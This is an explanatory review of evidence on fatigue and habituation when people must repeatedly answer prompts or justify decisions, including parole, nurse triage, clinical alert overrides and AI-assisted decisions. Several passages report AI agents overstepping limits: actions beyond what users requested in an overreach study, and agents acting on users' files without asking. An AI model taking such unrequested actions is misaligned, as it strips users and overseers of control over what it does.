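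A decline across days fits boredom or habit better than exhaustion. But the daily workload in these studies was light. The German students took about three seconds per item, so even 60 items nine times a day would take less than half an hour. People who barely tire from that may still tire during eight hours of work.

Averages can also hide opposite changes in different people. The Belgian students' average burden did not increase over time, but some said in interviews that the questions had become boring, while others had got used to the beeps. The statistical analysis confirmed that students differed considerably in how their burden changed.

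### Prompts that people can ignore

A person who is tired of questionnaires can ignore the prompt on her phone. Students in the German experiments missed between a quarter and a third of their prompts. The claims handler doesn't have that option, because every field has to be filled in.

It is unclear how often people skip prompts because they are fed up. When Belgian students said they had knowingly missed a prompt, they were asked why and could choose several reasons. They said they had been unable to respond in 70% of cases, that the beep disturbed them in 14%, that they were too stressed in 7% and that they didn't feel like it in 5%. On these figures, most missed prompts had little to do with fatigue, but the students gave reasons for only 273 of 2,366 missed prompts, and could do so only if they answered a later questionnaire. Students who had lost interest would have been less likely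 to answer one, and might not have wanted to admit it to the researchers.

Even a small number of skipped prompts could make the remaining answers look better than they would if people had to answer every prompt. Suppose a person gets 100 prompts, answers 70 and is careless in 4 of those, or about 6%. If she also had to answer the other 30, and was careless in 10 of them, the rate would rise to 14%. These numbers are invented, but 10 careless answers out of 30 isn't an extreme assumption for moments when she was busy, stressed or annoyed.

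Answers may get worse even when the response rate holds steady. *Understanding the Relationship Between Ecological Momentary Assessment Methods, Sensed Behavior, and Responsiveness* combined several studies in which people rated things such as stress and fatigue. The response rate did not decline over time, but the answers became more uniform and measured carelessness rose. The paper's indicator classed 56% of responses as careless, a share so high that it probably includes many accurate answers from people whose stress barely changed between prompts. The rise in measured carelessness is more informative than the 56% figure, but it could also have come from people's lives becoming more uniform, or from people settling on a usual answer that was roughly true.

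## Professional decisions and required reasons over a working day

Researchers have used records of professional work to look for decision fatigue, the proposed drift towards easier or default choices after making many decisions. These records come closer to the claims handler's situation than most surveys do. A nurse on a medical helpline, for example, has to decide what to do about every caller, and a wrong decision could harm someone, whereas people in a momentary survey can ignore their phones when they have had enough.

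### Cases that change during the day

The main weakness of these records is that cases rarely arrive in random order. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) studied a Swedish telephone service where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs to see someone in person. The nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8% of callers around 8 a.m., 19.3% around 6 p.m. and 21.1% around midnight.

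Andersson and colleagues give the pattern little weight as evidence that tired nurses are more cautious, because the nurses may have judged callers exactly as before while the callers were sicker at night. Most clinics are closed at midnight, and a person with a mild rash will probably wait until morning to call.

The claims handler's record could mislead in the same way. If simple claims tend to reach her in the afternoon, her reasons will get shorter because there is less to explain.

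### Parole hearings and meal breaks

The best-known evidence for decision fatigue comes from Israeli parole boards. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, recorded 1,112 rulings by eight judges, who heard about 23 cases a day at roughly six minutes each. Two meal breaks split the day into three sessions. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. Danziger and colleagues suggest that as judges tire, they increasingly keep to the status quo by refusing requests.

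Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, replied that this conclusion holds only if the order of cases is unrelated to the timing of the breaks. They examined the original data, added 227 decisions and interviewed people involved in the hearings. They argue that prisoners heard shortly after a break were more likely to have a lawyer. If lawyers improve a prisoner's chances, favourable rulings would cluster after breaks even if the judges never tired.

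Another objection, from Glöckner, is that judges may aim for sessions of a certain length. Favourable rulings took an average of 7.4 minutes and unfavourable ones 5.2. Suppose a judge sits for an hour and every ruling takes the average time for its kind. If she grants every request, she gets through eight cases. She can finish eleven only if she grants at most one request, so favourable rulings will be rare in the eleventh position whether or not she is tired.

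Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, tested both objections on 804 new rulings from the same setting. The share of prisoners granted parole fell from 60% to around 30% during a session, a much smaller drop than in the original data. The drop remained after they accounted for whether a lawyer was present, and they found little sign that a target session length was the main cause.

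This is useful support, but two of the four researchers had also worked on the original study. The two papers also describe the order of cases differently. Danziger and colleagues write that the order depended, with rare exceptions, on when the prisoner's lawyer arrived. Meier and colleagues write that, according to officials, the prison service set the order at random, although traffic could change it. Practice may have differed between the two study periods, but the case for fatigue depends on the order being close to random.

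Even a random case order wouldn't show that making decisions tired the judges. A meal break brings food, rest and perhaps a better mood, and the data can't separate their effects.

The judges' favourable written verdicts averaged 90 words and their unfavourable ones 47. If the share of favourable rulings falls from 65% to zero, the average verdict shrinks from about 75 words to 47, even if the judges explain each kind of ruling as fully as before. The claims handler's employer should therefore compare her reasons for accepting recommendations only with each other, and do the same for rejections, so that a change in what she decides isn't mistaken for a change in how carefully she explains it.

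### Scottish nurses between breaks

Allan and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical decisions and time since rest break*, analysed about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses at NHS 24, the Scottish medical helpline. They measured how often a nurse arranged for the caller to see another health professional the same day. This is the safest choice for the patient but uses the most resources.

The odds of a same-day referral rose by 5.5% (95% range 2.2% to 8.8%) with every call since the nurse's last break. They rose by 49% on average from just after one break to just before the next. For example, if half of callers got a same-day referral right after a break, about 60% would get one just before the next. The number of calls since the start of the shift made no significant difference.

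We would expect this pattern if decisions tire people and a short break restores them. But Allan and colleagues observed the nurses' breaks and didn't assign them. Nurses may find it hard to take a break when the lines are busy. If busy periods also bring sicker callers, the calls furthest from a break will include more people who need to be seen that day.

A shift towards caution doesn't necessarily mean the nurses became less accurate, either. They may have sent too many people to a doctor late in a run of calls, or too few at the beginning.

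### A stricter test in Sweden

Andersson and colleagues designed their study to avoid changes in the mix of callers and to avoid choosing an analysis after seeing the results. The study was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted their plan before they had access to the data. They had developed the plan using data from earlier calls to the same service.

The service assigns callers to nurses practically at random. In the early afternoon, nurses near the end of a morning shift take calls alongside nurses who have just started an afternoon shift. The morning nurses had worked 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked 0.6 hours and taken about 4. Both groups came largely from the same pool of staff and answered the same stream of callers.

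Andersson and colleagues also compared calls just before and just after breaks of 8 to 40 minutes, in periods when calls came in quick succession. They predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, and would more often choose their own usual rating for the type of complaint, such as chest pain.

The full dataset has 231,076 calls to 174 nurses, but the main tests used fewer than half of the calls. The table shows how many they used and the estimated effect of being at the more tiring point.

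| Comparison | Outcome | Calls | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of shift against start | Urgency, in standard deviations | 9,648 | 0.05 higher | 0.00 to 0.10 higher |
| End of shift against start | Odds of the nurse's usual rating | 6,158 | 7% higher | 6% lower to 20% higher |
| Before a break against after | Urgency, in standard deviations | 3,794 | 0.04 lower | 0.10 lower to 0.02 higher |
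| Before a break against after | Odds of the nurse's usual rating | 2,779 | 9% lower | 23% lower to 6% higher |

Andersson and colleagues designed their study to detect a difference of 0.20 standard deviations, half the effect in an earlier study of an orthopaedic clinic, where the share of patients scheduled for an operation fell from about 40% to 20% over a half-day shift. Their results make a difference of 0.20 standard deviations very unlikely. Their best estimate is that nurses at the end of a shift rate one caller in 14 a level higher than a fresh nurse would, and the top of the estimated range is one caller in seven.

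They also report that the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted one. This is less conclusive than it sounds, because the figure is a Bayes factor, which depends on how large an effect the researchers allow for in the alternative hypothesis. On the urgency scale, they allowed for effects with a standard deviation of 10 points, although ratings can differ by at most 4. Predictions that extreme fit the end-of-shift result poorly. If we instead allow for effects of around 0.28 points, the difference the study was designed to find, a rough calculation gives odds close to even. The ranges in the table are a better guide, and they are consistent with a small effect at the end of a shift.

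### How far the two nurse studies conflict

The end-of-shift comparison agrees with the Scottish study, in which total work since the start of the shift also made no clear difference, but the two studies' findings on breaks conflict.

The Swedish test of breaks was weak because the calls it compared differed little in their distance from a break. Nurses took about 21 calls in a typical shift, with a lunch break and one or two shorter ones, so a run between breaks might be seven calls long. The last five calls of such a run are on average only two calls further from the previous break than the first five of the next run. At the Scottish rate, the odds of a cautious decision would rise by about 11% over two calls, not 49%. The Swedish estimate pointed in the other direction, and the top of its range corresponds to an increase of roughly 4%. The results still conflict, but by much less than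 a comparison of "49%" with "no evidence" implies.

The researchers had no record of when the Swedish nurses rested, so they counted gaps between calls as breaks. A nurse could have spent a 20-minute gap on paperwork, which would hide some of the benefit of resting. The nurses also had software that guided them through the caller's symptoms, which may have kept their ratings steady when they were tired.

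Neither study could check whether a decision was right. A tired nurse who rates some callers too high and others too low makes more mistakes, but her average rating stays the same. The test of usual ratings would detect her mistakes only if she made them by falling back on habit.

The Swedish nurses did not clearly speed up either. Their calls were perhaps 15 seconds shorter at the end of a shift than at the start, but about 15 seconds longer before a break than after one. Andersson and colleagues had decided in advance to treat call length as exploratory, because tired people might cut a call short or need longer to understand the caller.

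### Eighty-two studies of health professionals

*Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) found 82 relevant publications, 72 of them quantitative. Researchers reported a significant effect in 45% of the cases where they had tested for decision fatigue. The decisions included diagnoses, tests, prescriptions and treatments.

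If decision fatigue didn't exist and every test were sound, only about 5% of tests should have come out significant, so the 45% that did are far too many to be chance. But if sicker patients tend to come later in the day at most clinics, dozens of studies can share the same error, and counting significant results doesn't remove it. The other 55% of tests aren't clear evidence against decision fatigue either, because a small study can easily miss a real effect.

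Researchers have also had a lot of freedom to decide what counts as fatigue. Andersson and colleagues point out that studies have attributed more antibiotic prescriptions, fewer operations and higher urgency ratings to it. Each may be the easy option in its setting, but researchers who decide which option is easy after seeing the trend can attribute almost any trend to fatigue. Maier and colleagues also criticize inconsistent definitions and inadequate measures.

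The review makes it quite likely that health professionals' decisions often change during a shift. It is much weaker evidence that making decisions is itself what tires people. When it was almost random whether a caller reached a fresh or a tired nurse, any effect was small.

### What clinicians write when they must give a reason

Hospital software warns clinicians about problems such as harmful drug interactions or allergies. A clinician who overrides the warning often has to choose a reason from a menu or type one. These override records are probably the closest in this field to the claims handler's reasoning prompts.

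*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers about 4.2 million overridden alerts at two Saudi hospitals. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* covers 6,551 at a tertiary hospital, and *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 496 in primary care.

| Setting | No reason given | Most common menu choice | Reason typed in |
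|---|---|---|---|
| Two Saudi hospitals | 38% | "Physician approved override" (43%) | 0.3% |
| Tertiary hospital | 13% | "Will monitor as recommended" (33%) | 0.6% |
| Primary care | 16% chose "other" and didn't explain | "Will monitor as recommended" (44%) | 3.6% |

In the Saudi hospitals, about four in five overrides came with either no reason or a statement that a physician had approved the override, without saying why. Of the 13,461 typed entries, 68% were meaningless, such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Others were readable but hardly more informative, such as "allowed by doctor".

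Only about three overrides in a thousand had a typed entry, and the people who made them may have been unusual, so we can't conclude that two thirds of people would type nonsense if they had to write something. But the entries do show that a filled field is not evidence of a reason, and an employer who counts completed fields would miss the problem.

Reasons chosen from a menu are harder to judge. "Patient has already tolerated this combination" is a good reason if it is true, and it may be true of many patients. "Will monitor as recommended" is a promise that a clinician can select with one click without meaning it, so someone would have to check whether the clinician later ordered the test.

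Clinicians widely use the same few phrases to explain why they override alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, lists "will monitor" among the most common reasons for overriding both allergy alerts and interaction alerts. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023. Their most common reason, at 43%, was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", even though the alerts were about allergies.

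A poor reason can accompany a good decision. In the primary care study, reviewers judged 158 of the 496 overrides (32%) inappropriate, mostly because the drug combination put the patient at risk. That judgement concerns the prescription rather than the stated reason. A clinician may be right to override an alert but too busy to explain why, or may give a plausible reason for a dangerous prescription.

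Clinicians sometimes write useful reasons. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in people with kidney disease. It appeared 1,243 times and drew 98 written comments, about one for every 13 alerts. Some clinicians wrote that the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug, and others that they disagreed with the advice or that another doctor was responsible. The Saudi hospitals had about one typed entry for every 300 overrides. Perhaps clinicians commented more on the kidney disease alert because it concerned a specific treatment decision, but the two systems differed in too many ways to be sure.

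All these figures are totals over a whole period, so they can't show whether clinicians' reasons got worse with repetition or later in the day. Leaving 38% of fields blank throughout would give the same total as starting at 10% and rising steadily to 66%.

Some dismissals have little to do with either. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for some other purpose. A doctor looking for a blood result will dismiss such an alert even if it is the first of her day. A rest break would not help, so the remedy is to show the alert at a different moment.

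### Tired by evening, or used to the alert

Habituation means responding less to something because it has become familiar. People often use "alert fatigue" for both habituation and tiredness, but only tiredness should wear off overnight, as with momentary surveys. If the claims handler's reasons are as short on Tuesday morning as they were late on Monday, she is more likely to have got used to the prompt, or concluded that nobody reads her answers, than to be tired.

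Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for this fatigue. One was overload, in which clinicians have too much information to sort useful alerts from useless ones, and the other was desensitisation, in which an alert loses its effect as clinicians get used to it. They used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, with about 1.27 million reminders (to offer a vaccine, for example) and 326,000 drug alerts.

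Clinicians accepted about a fifth of reminders and fewer than one in a hundred drug alerts. Those who saw more patients or had more appointments in a year were no less likely to accept an alert. But acceptance of reminders was 30% lower with each extra reminder per appointment. A clinician who accepted 20% of reminders when she got three per appointment would accept about 14% if she got four.

About a quarter of reminders were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already received the same reminder about the same patient that year. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats.

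The findings of Ancker and colleagues don't rule out fatigue during a shift. They measured workload per year, so a clinician who became careless every afternoon would look the same as one who was slightly careless all day. Clinicians with more appointments may also be the ones who cope best with them.

The effect of repeats also has an innocent explanation. Clinicians overrode later repeats of a reminder 88% of the time if they had overridden it the first time, and 52% of the time if they had accepted it. A doctor who considered in March whether a patient needed a test, and decided against it, can reasonably dismiss the same reminder in June without thinking it through again, unless something about the patient has changed. The same applies to a claims handler who pastes an earlier reason into an identical claim.

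Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitisation by following six new reminders for at least six months. Only one, for flu vaccination, showed an early peak and then a fall, possibly because more patients had been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. This is weak evidence against habituation in general, because recipients typically already received more than 4,000 reminders a year and may have stopped paying attention long before the new ones arrived.

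Other evidence does point to habituation. Ancker and colleagues cite a study by Embi and Leonard of an alert that asked doctors to refer patients to a clinical trial. The response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. That decline is far too slow for tiredness within a shift to explain. But doctors may also have seen the alert again for patients they had already decided weren't suitable for the trial, in which case ignoring it was sensible.

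Ancker and colleagues also describe a randomised trial by Baseman and colleagues, who sent people public health messages by email, fax or text. With each additional message per week, the odds of remembering a message's content fell by 41%. Random assignment makes this better evidence that frequency itself does harm, although forgetting a message isn't the same as ignoring an on-screen alert.

### Rating one meeting after another

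Rating a meeting is more like answering a short survey than responding to a drug alert, but employees do it during the working day. Hosseinkashi, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024), in *Meeting Effectiveness and Inclusiveness*, added a two-question survey to the end of randomly chosen remote meetings. Employees gave one to five stars for how effective the meeting was and how included they felt. They could close the survey or let it disappear after 30 seconds.

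The longer the post-meeting survey ran, the fewer people answered and the more of them gave four or five stars. Better meetings could explain the higher ratings, so the researchers varied how often people got the survey. For two weeks, they randomly assigned about 4,600 colleagues at Microsoft to receive it after 1%, 5% or 15% of their meetings. A fourth group also got it after 15% of meetings, but never twice within seven days. This group gave the fewest perfect scores, and frequent surveys without such a gap could push ratings up. Because the groups were random, their meetings should have been similar in quality, so repeated requests probably made the ratings less informative.

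Very quick answers may be part of the reason, since someone who wants to dismiss the survey can quickly give five stars on both questions. When Hosseinkashi and colleagues removed responses that took less than four seconds, the share of people who gave five stars on both fell by 14 percentage points.

In another experiment, with about 8,000 employees, the original survey showed a second page asking what would have made the meeting better only if someone gave fewer than five stars. When the researchers removed that page for a random half of the participants, the share of five-star ratings fell significantly. They attribute this to the lower mental effort of a one-page survey. A more specific explanation is that people had learned that they could avoid the second page by giving five stars, just as survey respondents learn to say no to filter questions. If so, the claims handler's employer should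 expect her to accept more recommendations if rejections require a second form, even when she is alert.

The ratings didn't differ significantly by time of day, which gives little support to the idea that fatigue builds up during the day. People whose next meeting began within five minutes gave lower ratings, so being in a hurry doesn't explain the surplus of five-star scores. But employees with more meetings in a day were less likely to respond and more likely to give five stars. Too many meetings may have worn them out, or people who have many meetings may be the ones who like or run them. Comparing the same employee's ratings on busy and quiet days would help to distinguish these explanations.

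## Reasoning prompts across a day of AI-assisted decisions

Hospital override records don't show whether requiring a written reason improves the decision. If it doesn't, an employer loses little when the reasons get worse.

### Whether writing a reason catches errors

A 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos strongly influenced the idea of making people stop and think before they accept an AI's advice. It used the term "cognitive forcing functions" for features that do this. For example, the software may delay its advice or make users commit to their own answer first.

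In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested the effect of requiring reasons for decisions among 129 students in an American data science course. Each student drafted a short proposal, and a language model returned eight suggestions for improving it. Four were sound and four had deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references. The students accepted or rejected each suggestion, and a randomly chosen half also had to write a reason for each decision.

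Students who wrote reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% among those who didn't. That is about one fewer of the four flawed suggestions each student saw. Students who wrote reasons accepted sound suggestions at least as often (86% compared with 81%), so the requirement didn't just make them suspicious of every suggestion.

The extra time may have mattered more than the reasons. Among students who didn't simply accept all eight suggestions, the median time was 297 seconds with reasons and 121 seconds without. Tao and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suggest adding a group that writes something equally long that doesn't evaluate the suggestion. Asking for a reason may also have hinted that some suggestions deserved doubt.

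Many of the reasons were poor. Students who accepted flawed suggestions often wrote something like "worth adding", or repeated the AI's argument for them. Some correctly rejected every flawed suggestion but gave "Not really necessary" as the reason each time. Of those who rejected the invented theory, 24 said that it contradicted their argument or had nothing to do with it, and 18 of them gave no other objection. Only 14 students mentioned a factual problem. As with doctors' override reasons, the quality of the text was a poor guide to whether the decision was right.

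Forcing people to reflect doesn't always help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three interventions meant to force reflection failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. They failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, and these people may also be the first to lose patience with 60 prompts a day.

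### From the first decision to the eighth

The students saw all eight suggestions at once, so their answers can't show whether the benefit fades. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions one after another, in about 15 minutes. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's advice and could then switch. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right. One group got sound advice on all eight decisions, and the other got it on six.

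Of the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highly, those who got advice every time became less likely to correct a wrong first answer by switching to the AI's, doing so in 57% of cases early on and 41% later. Among those who sometimes got no advice, the share rose from 61% to 67%. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the fall to the accumulating burden of evaluating advice, since the advice never got worse.

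The analysis was exploratory and used only 182 answers, and chance could explain the fall from 57% to 41% (p = 0.08). The last two decisions also came from a separate set of questions, which may explain some of the fall. The later 26-point gap between the groups is more convincing, because both groups' questions came from the same sets.

Burden also explains less than the researchers suggest. On the last two decisions, self-rated experts accepted advice 15 percentage points more often if the AI had sometimes withheld it. In the researchers' own model, a difference in reported burden accounts for only about 2 of those points. Eight decisions in a quarter of an hour would hardly exhaust anyone, so annoyance at an AI that always gives advice seems at least as likely an explanation.

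These people also increasingly ignored good advice, whereas the claims handler's employer would worry about her accepting the AI's recommendations too readily. Their own first answer was already in place on the second screen, so keeping it took less effort than switching. The claims handler's software shows her the AI's recommendation, and accepting it is probably the easier option. Declining effort could therefore lower the acceptance rate on one screen and raise it on another, so the rate is a bad measure of how carefully people decide.

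Some short experiments find no decline in how well people judge an AI's advice. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared how often people followed an AI when it was right and when it was wrong. When the AI gave written explanations, the difference stayed about the same between phases of the experiment. When it showed its confidence in each answer, people got better at telling good advice from bad. Over a short session, learning about the AI can outweigh any fatigue.

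### Eighteen approvals in eleven minutes

AI agents, which do tasks such as sending emails or buying tickets, often ask the user for permission before they act. Approving such a request is much like accepting a recommendation. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a "simulated day" of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested. The whole study took about 11 minutes.

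One group had to approve or deny all 18 actions. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and then decided only the cases their rules didn't settle. The group with rules got fewer prompts, 10.9 on average, but approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the other group. This is the opposite of what we would expect if prompts wore people out, because the group with fewer prompts should then have been more careful.

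Part of this gap could arise because people who chose "never" didn't see those actions, which left the more permissive people in the comparison. But that can't explain the whole gap, because 60% of all unrequested actions went ahead in the group with rules, including those that the rules blocked or allowed automatically. A more serious problem is that Yan later recruited extra people for that group alone, so the assignment wasn't fully random.

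The experiment is good evidence that cutting prompts doesn't by itself make the remaining approvals more careful. It is much weaker evidence about fatigue, since people who approved everything spent less than two and a half minutes on their decisions. It also doesn't allow a fair comparison of early and late decisions, because their order varied only within the morning, afternoon and evening parts of the simulated day.

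### Developers who approve nearly everything

Software developers answer far more of these requests. Claude Code is the AI company Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. Its users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026).

If 97 commands in 100 are harmless, a developer who reads every command will approve 97% of them, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. A plan also gives a developer much more to disagree with than a single command does.

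Anthropic therefore ran a test with a known right answer. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is the most direct evidence of a decline in AI-assisted decisions. If the testers divided simply into an early and a late group, about 300 would have been in the late one, and a 12-point gap would be far too big to be chance. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the gap compares different people. Anthropic's account doesn't state whether the vendor randomized the command's position. Someone who clicks through prompts without reading them will reach prompt 50 sooner, and a careful reader may never get there. If so, the late group would have done worse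 from the start.

Most of the failure was present from the start. Early in a session, about 83% of testers let the dangerous command through, and if nobody had got any worse, the overall catch rate would have been about 17% instead of 13.6%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in a poor human score, because it was announcing an automated check that caught 89% of the same commands.

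Many people avoid approval prompts altogether. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the agent had acted without asking, and some users had chosen this because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 users said they clicked "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. The claims handler has no such button, but pasting the same sentence into every field has nearly the same effect.

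Experienced users also approve more in advance. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its agents. According to The Decoder's article on that analysis, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the share grows with experience. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than from growing trust. It may also come from trust that the agent has earned. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how many approved actions were mistakes.

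### How few decisions people made

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared different reflection prompts, such as questions about the assumptions behind an AI's plan, with no prompt. Its 214 participants each did five tasks.

| Experiment | People | Decisions or tasks per person | Had to write reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* | 214 | 5 | No, but most groups had to respond to a reflection prompt |
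| Tao and colleagues | 129 | 8 | Yes, in one group |
| Wolczynski and colleagues | 455 | 8 | No, but they had to answer before seeing the advice |
| Yan | 113 | 18 | No |
| Anthropic | 1,053 | More than 50 for some | No |

Only one experiment here required participants to give reasons, and it stopped at eight decisions, a number a claims handler passes about an hour into the day. The only experiment with more than 50 decisions did not ask for reasons. No known study follows people through a full working day of writing reasons for AI-assisted decisions, let alone several weeks.

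Long experiments with AI are feasible. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week experiment in which most of the 1,364 participants discussed personal matters with an AI. But asking a chatbot about relationships is too different from deciding claims to tell us much about the claims handler.

### Four assumed curves for 60 decisions

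Without such a study, we can only work out what different kinds of decline would look like. Every number in this projection is an assumption. Let a thoughtful reason be one that names something in the claim that the handler actually weighed, and let p(t) be the chance that her reason for decision t is thoughtful. The expected number in a day is then:

thoughtful reasons = p(1) + p(2) + … + p(60)

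She starts the day at 90% in each case.

| Assumed pattern | p(t) | At decision 20 | At decision 40 | At decision 60 | Thoughtful reasons in a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decline | 0.9 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 54 |
| Slow fade | 0.9 − 0.4 × (t − 1) ÷ 59 | 77% | 64% | 50% | 42 |
| Sudden stop by some | 0.9 up to decision 20, then 0.9 for 70% of workers and 0 for the other 30% | 90% | 63% | 63% | 43 |
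| Early drop | 0.5 + 0.4 × e^(−(t − 1) ÷ 10) | 56% | 51% | 50% | 34 |

With no decline, the total is 60 × 0.9 = 54. A slow fade from 90% to 50% averages 70%, and 60 × 0.7 = 42. In the sudden stop, 70% of workers write 54 thoughtful reasons and 30% write 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the average is 0.7 × 54 + 0.3 × 18 = 43.2. For the early drop, the constant of 10 means that the part of p(t) above 50% shrinks by about 63% every ten decisions. The sum is:

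60 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (1 − e^(−6)) ÷ (1 − e^(−0.1)) = 34.2

The sudden stop is worth considering because some people's responses to long questionnaires change at one point and stay changed. The early drop is modeled on response times in momentary surveys, which fall most during the first day or two. This is a pessimistic reading of that evidence, since faster answers aren't necessarily less thoughtful.

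An employer can't tell from the team's average alone whether everyone is gradually writing fewer thoughtful reasons (an average of 42 per worker) or some workers have suddenly stopped writing them (43), but counts for individual workers would show the difference. In a gradual decline, nearly everyone would write between 35 and 49 thoughtful reasons. If some workers stopped suddenly, most of the team would write about 54 and the rest about 18, with hardly anyone near the average.

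The two patterns call for different remedies. Suppose a supervisor has time to talk to three workers in ten, and each conversation brings the worker back to 90% for the whole day. If those three are the ones who stop at decision 20, the team's average rises from 43 to 54 thoughtful reasons a day. If everyone fades slowly, no three workers stand out, and helping any three raises the average only from 42 to about 46. Shorter stints for everybody would then make more sense. With a break after decision 30 that fully restored people, each worker would lose about 6 thoughtful reasons a day to the slow fade instead of 12.

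Such a break would help just as much when workers suddenly stop giving reasons, if they started again afterwards. But a worker who stopped because she decided that nobody reads her reasons won't start again after lunch.

If the early drop happens because people get used to the prompt, a night's sleep may not help either. The claims handler would then start her second day near 50% and write about 30 thoughtful reasons a day from then on. An employer might respond by asking for fewer reasons. With ten prompts a day instead of 60, the early-drop formula gives a higher share of thoughtful reasons (77% instead of 57%), but only about 8 of them instead of 34. Asking less often therefore helps only if the employer can aim the prompts at decisions that are likely to be wrong, or if an occasional prompt keeps people careful between prompts.

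The 90% starting point may well be too high. When Tao and colleagues required students to give reasons, the students still accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, and fatigue from a long day of decisions can't explain that.

We can also use the students' results to roughly estimate how much the prompts would help. Suppose that 3 of the 60 recommendations are wrong, and that the claims handler rejects 59% of wrong ones when she has to write reasons and 35% when she doesn't. Without any decline, the prompts would catch about 0.7 more errors a day. If that benefit shrinks in proportion to the number of thoughtful reasons, an early drop would reduce it to about 0.45. The students spent roughly 22 seconds longer per suggestion when they wrote reasons, which would add about 22 minutes a day over 60 claims. Depending on how much a wrong claim costs, the prompts might not be worth that time even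 if nobody ever tires.

### What could change the curve

Practice could improve the handler's reasons over the day. By her fortieth claim, she may write "damage predates policy, see photo 3", which is shorter than her morning reasons and better than most of them.

Higher stakes would probably slow a decline. Students knew that their exercise was ungraded, and Anthropic's testers knew that the code wasn't theirs. A claims handler who expects an auditor to question her about a payment has more reason to keep reading. But if the last 200 recommendations were all fine, the stakes may not seem as high to her as they do to her employer.

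The effect of feedback is harder to predict. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) studies a sequence in which people decide, see the AI's advice, revise their answer and then learn whether they were right. They rate their trust in the AI after each round, and an AI mistake that misleads them is likely to lower that trust. The claims handler usually doesn't learn the outcome. Telling her about an error she let through should make her more careful for a while. However, if 57 of 60 recommendations are right, she would mostly learn from complete feedback that checking was unnecessary, so the employer should make sure she hears about the errors.

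Mixing different kinds of claim might also help, because a reason written for a burst pipe won't fit a stolen bicycle. It would at least make pasted reasons easy to spot. But constantly switching between kinds of claim takes effort, so variety could increase fatigue while reducing boredom.

### Prompts only when the worker and the AI disagree

Another way to ask for fewer reasons is to have the claims handler record her decision first, then require a reason only if the AI recommends something different. If the recommendation matches her decision on 80% of claims, she writes 12 reasons a day instead of 60. Under the early-drop formula, about 9 of the 12 would be thoughtful, and all 12 would concern claims on which either she or the AI is wrong.

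This arrangement misses every case where both make the same mistake. It also still requires her to think about 60 claims before seeing any advice, and her care could fade just as her reasons would.

If she has to give a reason only when her final decision goes against the AI's recommendation, she can avoid the work by accepting it, much as survey respondents say no to avoid follow-up questions. The software should ask for a reason whenever her first decision differed from the recommendation, whether or not she then changes her mind. She may still learn to guess what the AI will recommend and enter that. Recommendations that are wrong in unpredictable ways would expose this, because someone only guessing the AI's usual answer would miss them.

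### Reasons that another AI drafts

An employer can learn something from the claims handler's reasons if she writes them herself, but she could ask an AI to write them instead. She could paste in the claim and the recommendation and get back three fluent sentences that mention the right policy date and invoice. Her reasons would stay long, specific and varied all day. The text would show no signs of fatigue, and her employer might conclude that the problem was solved.

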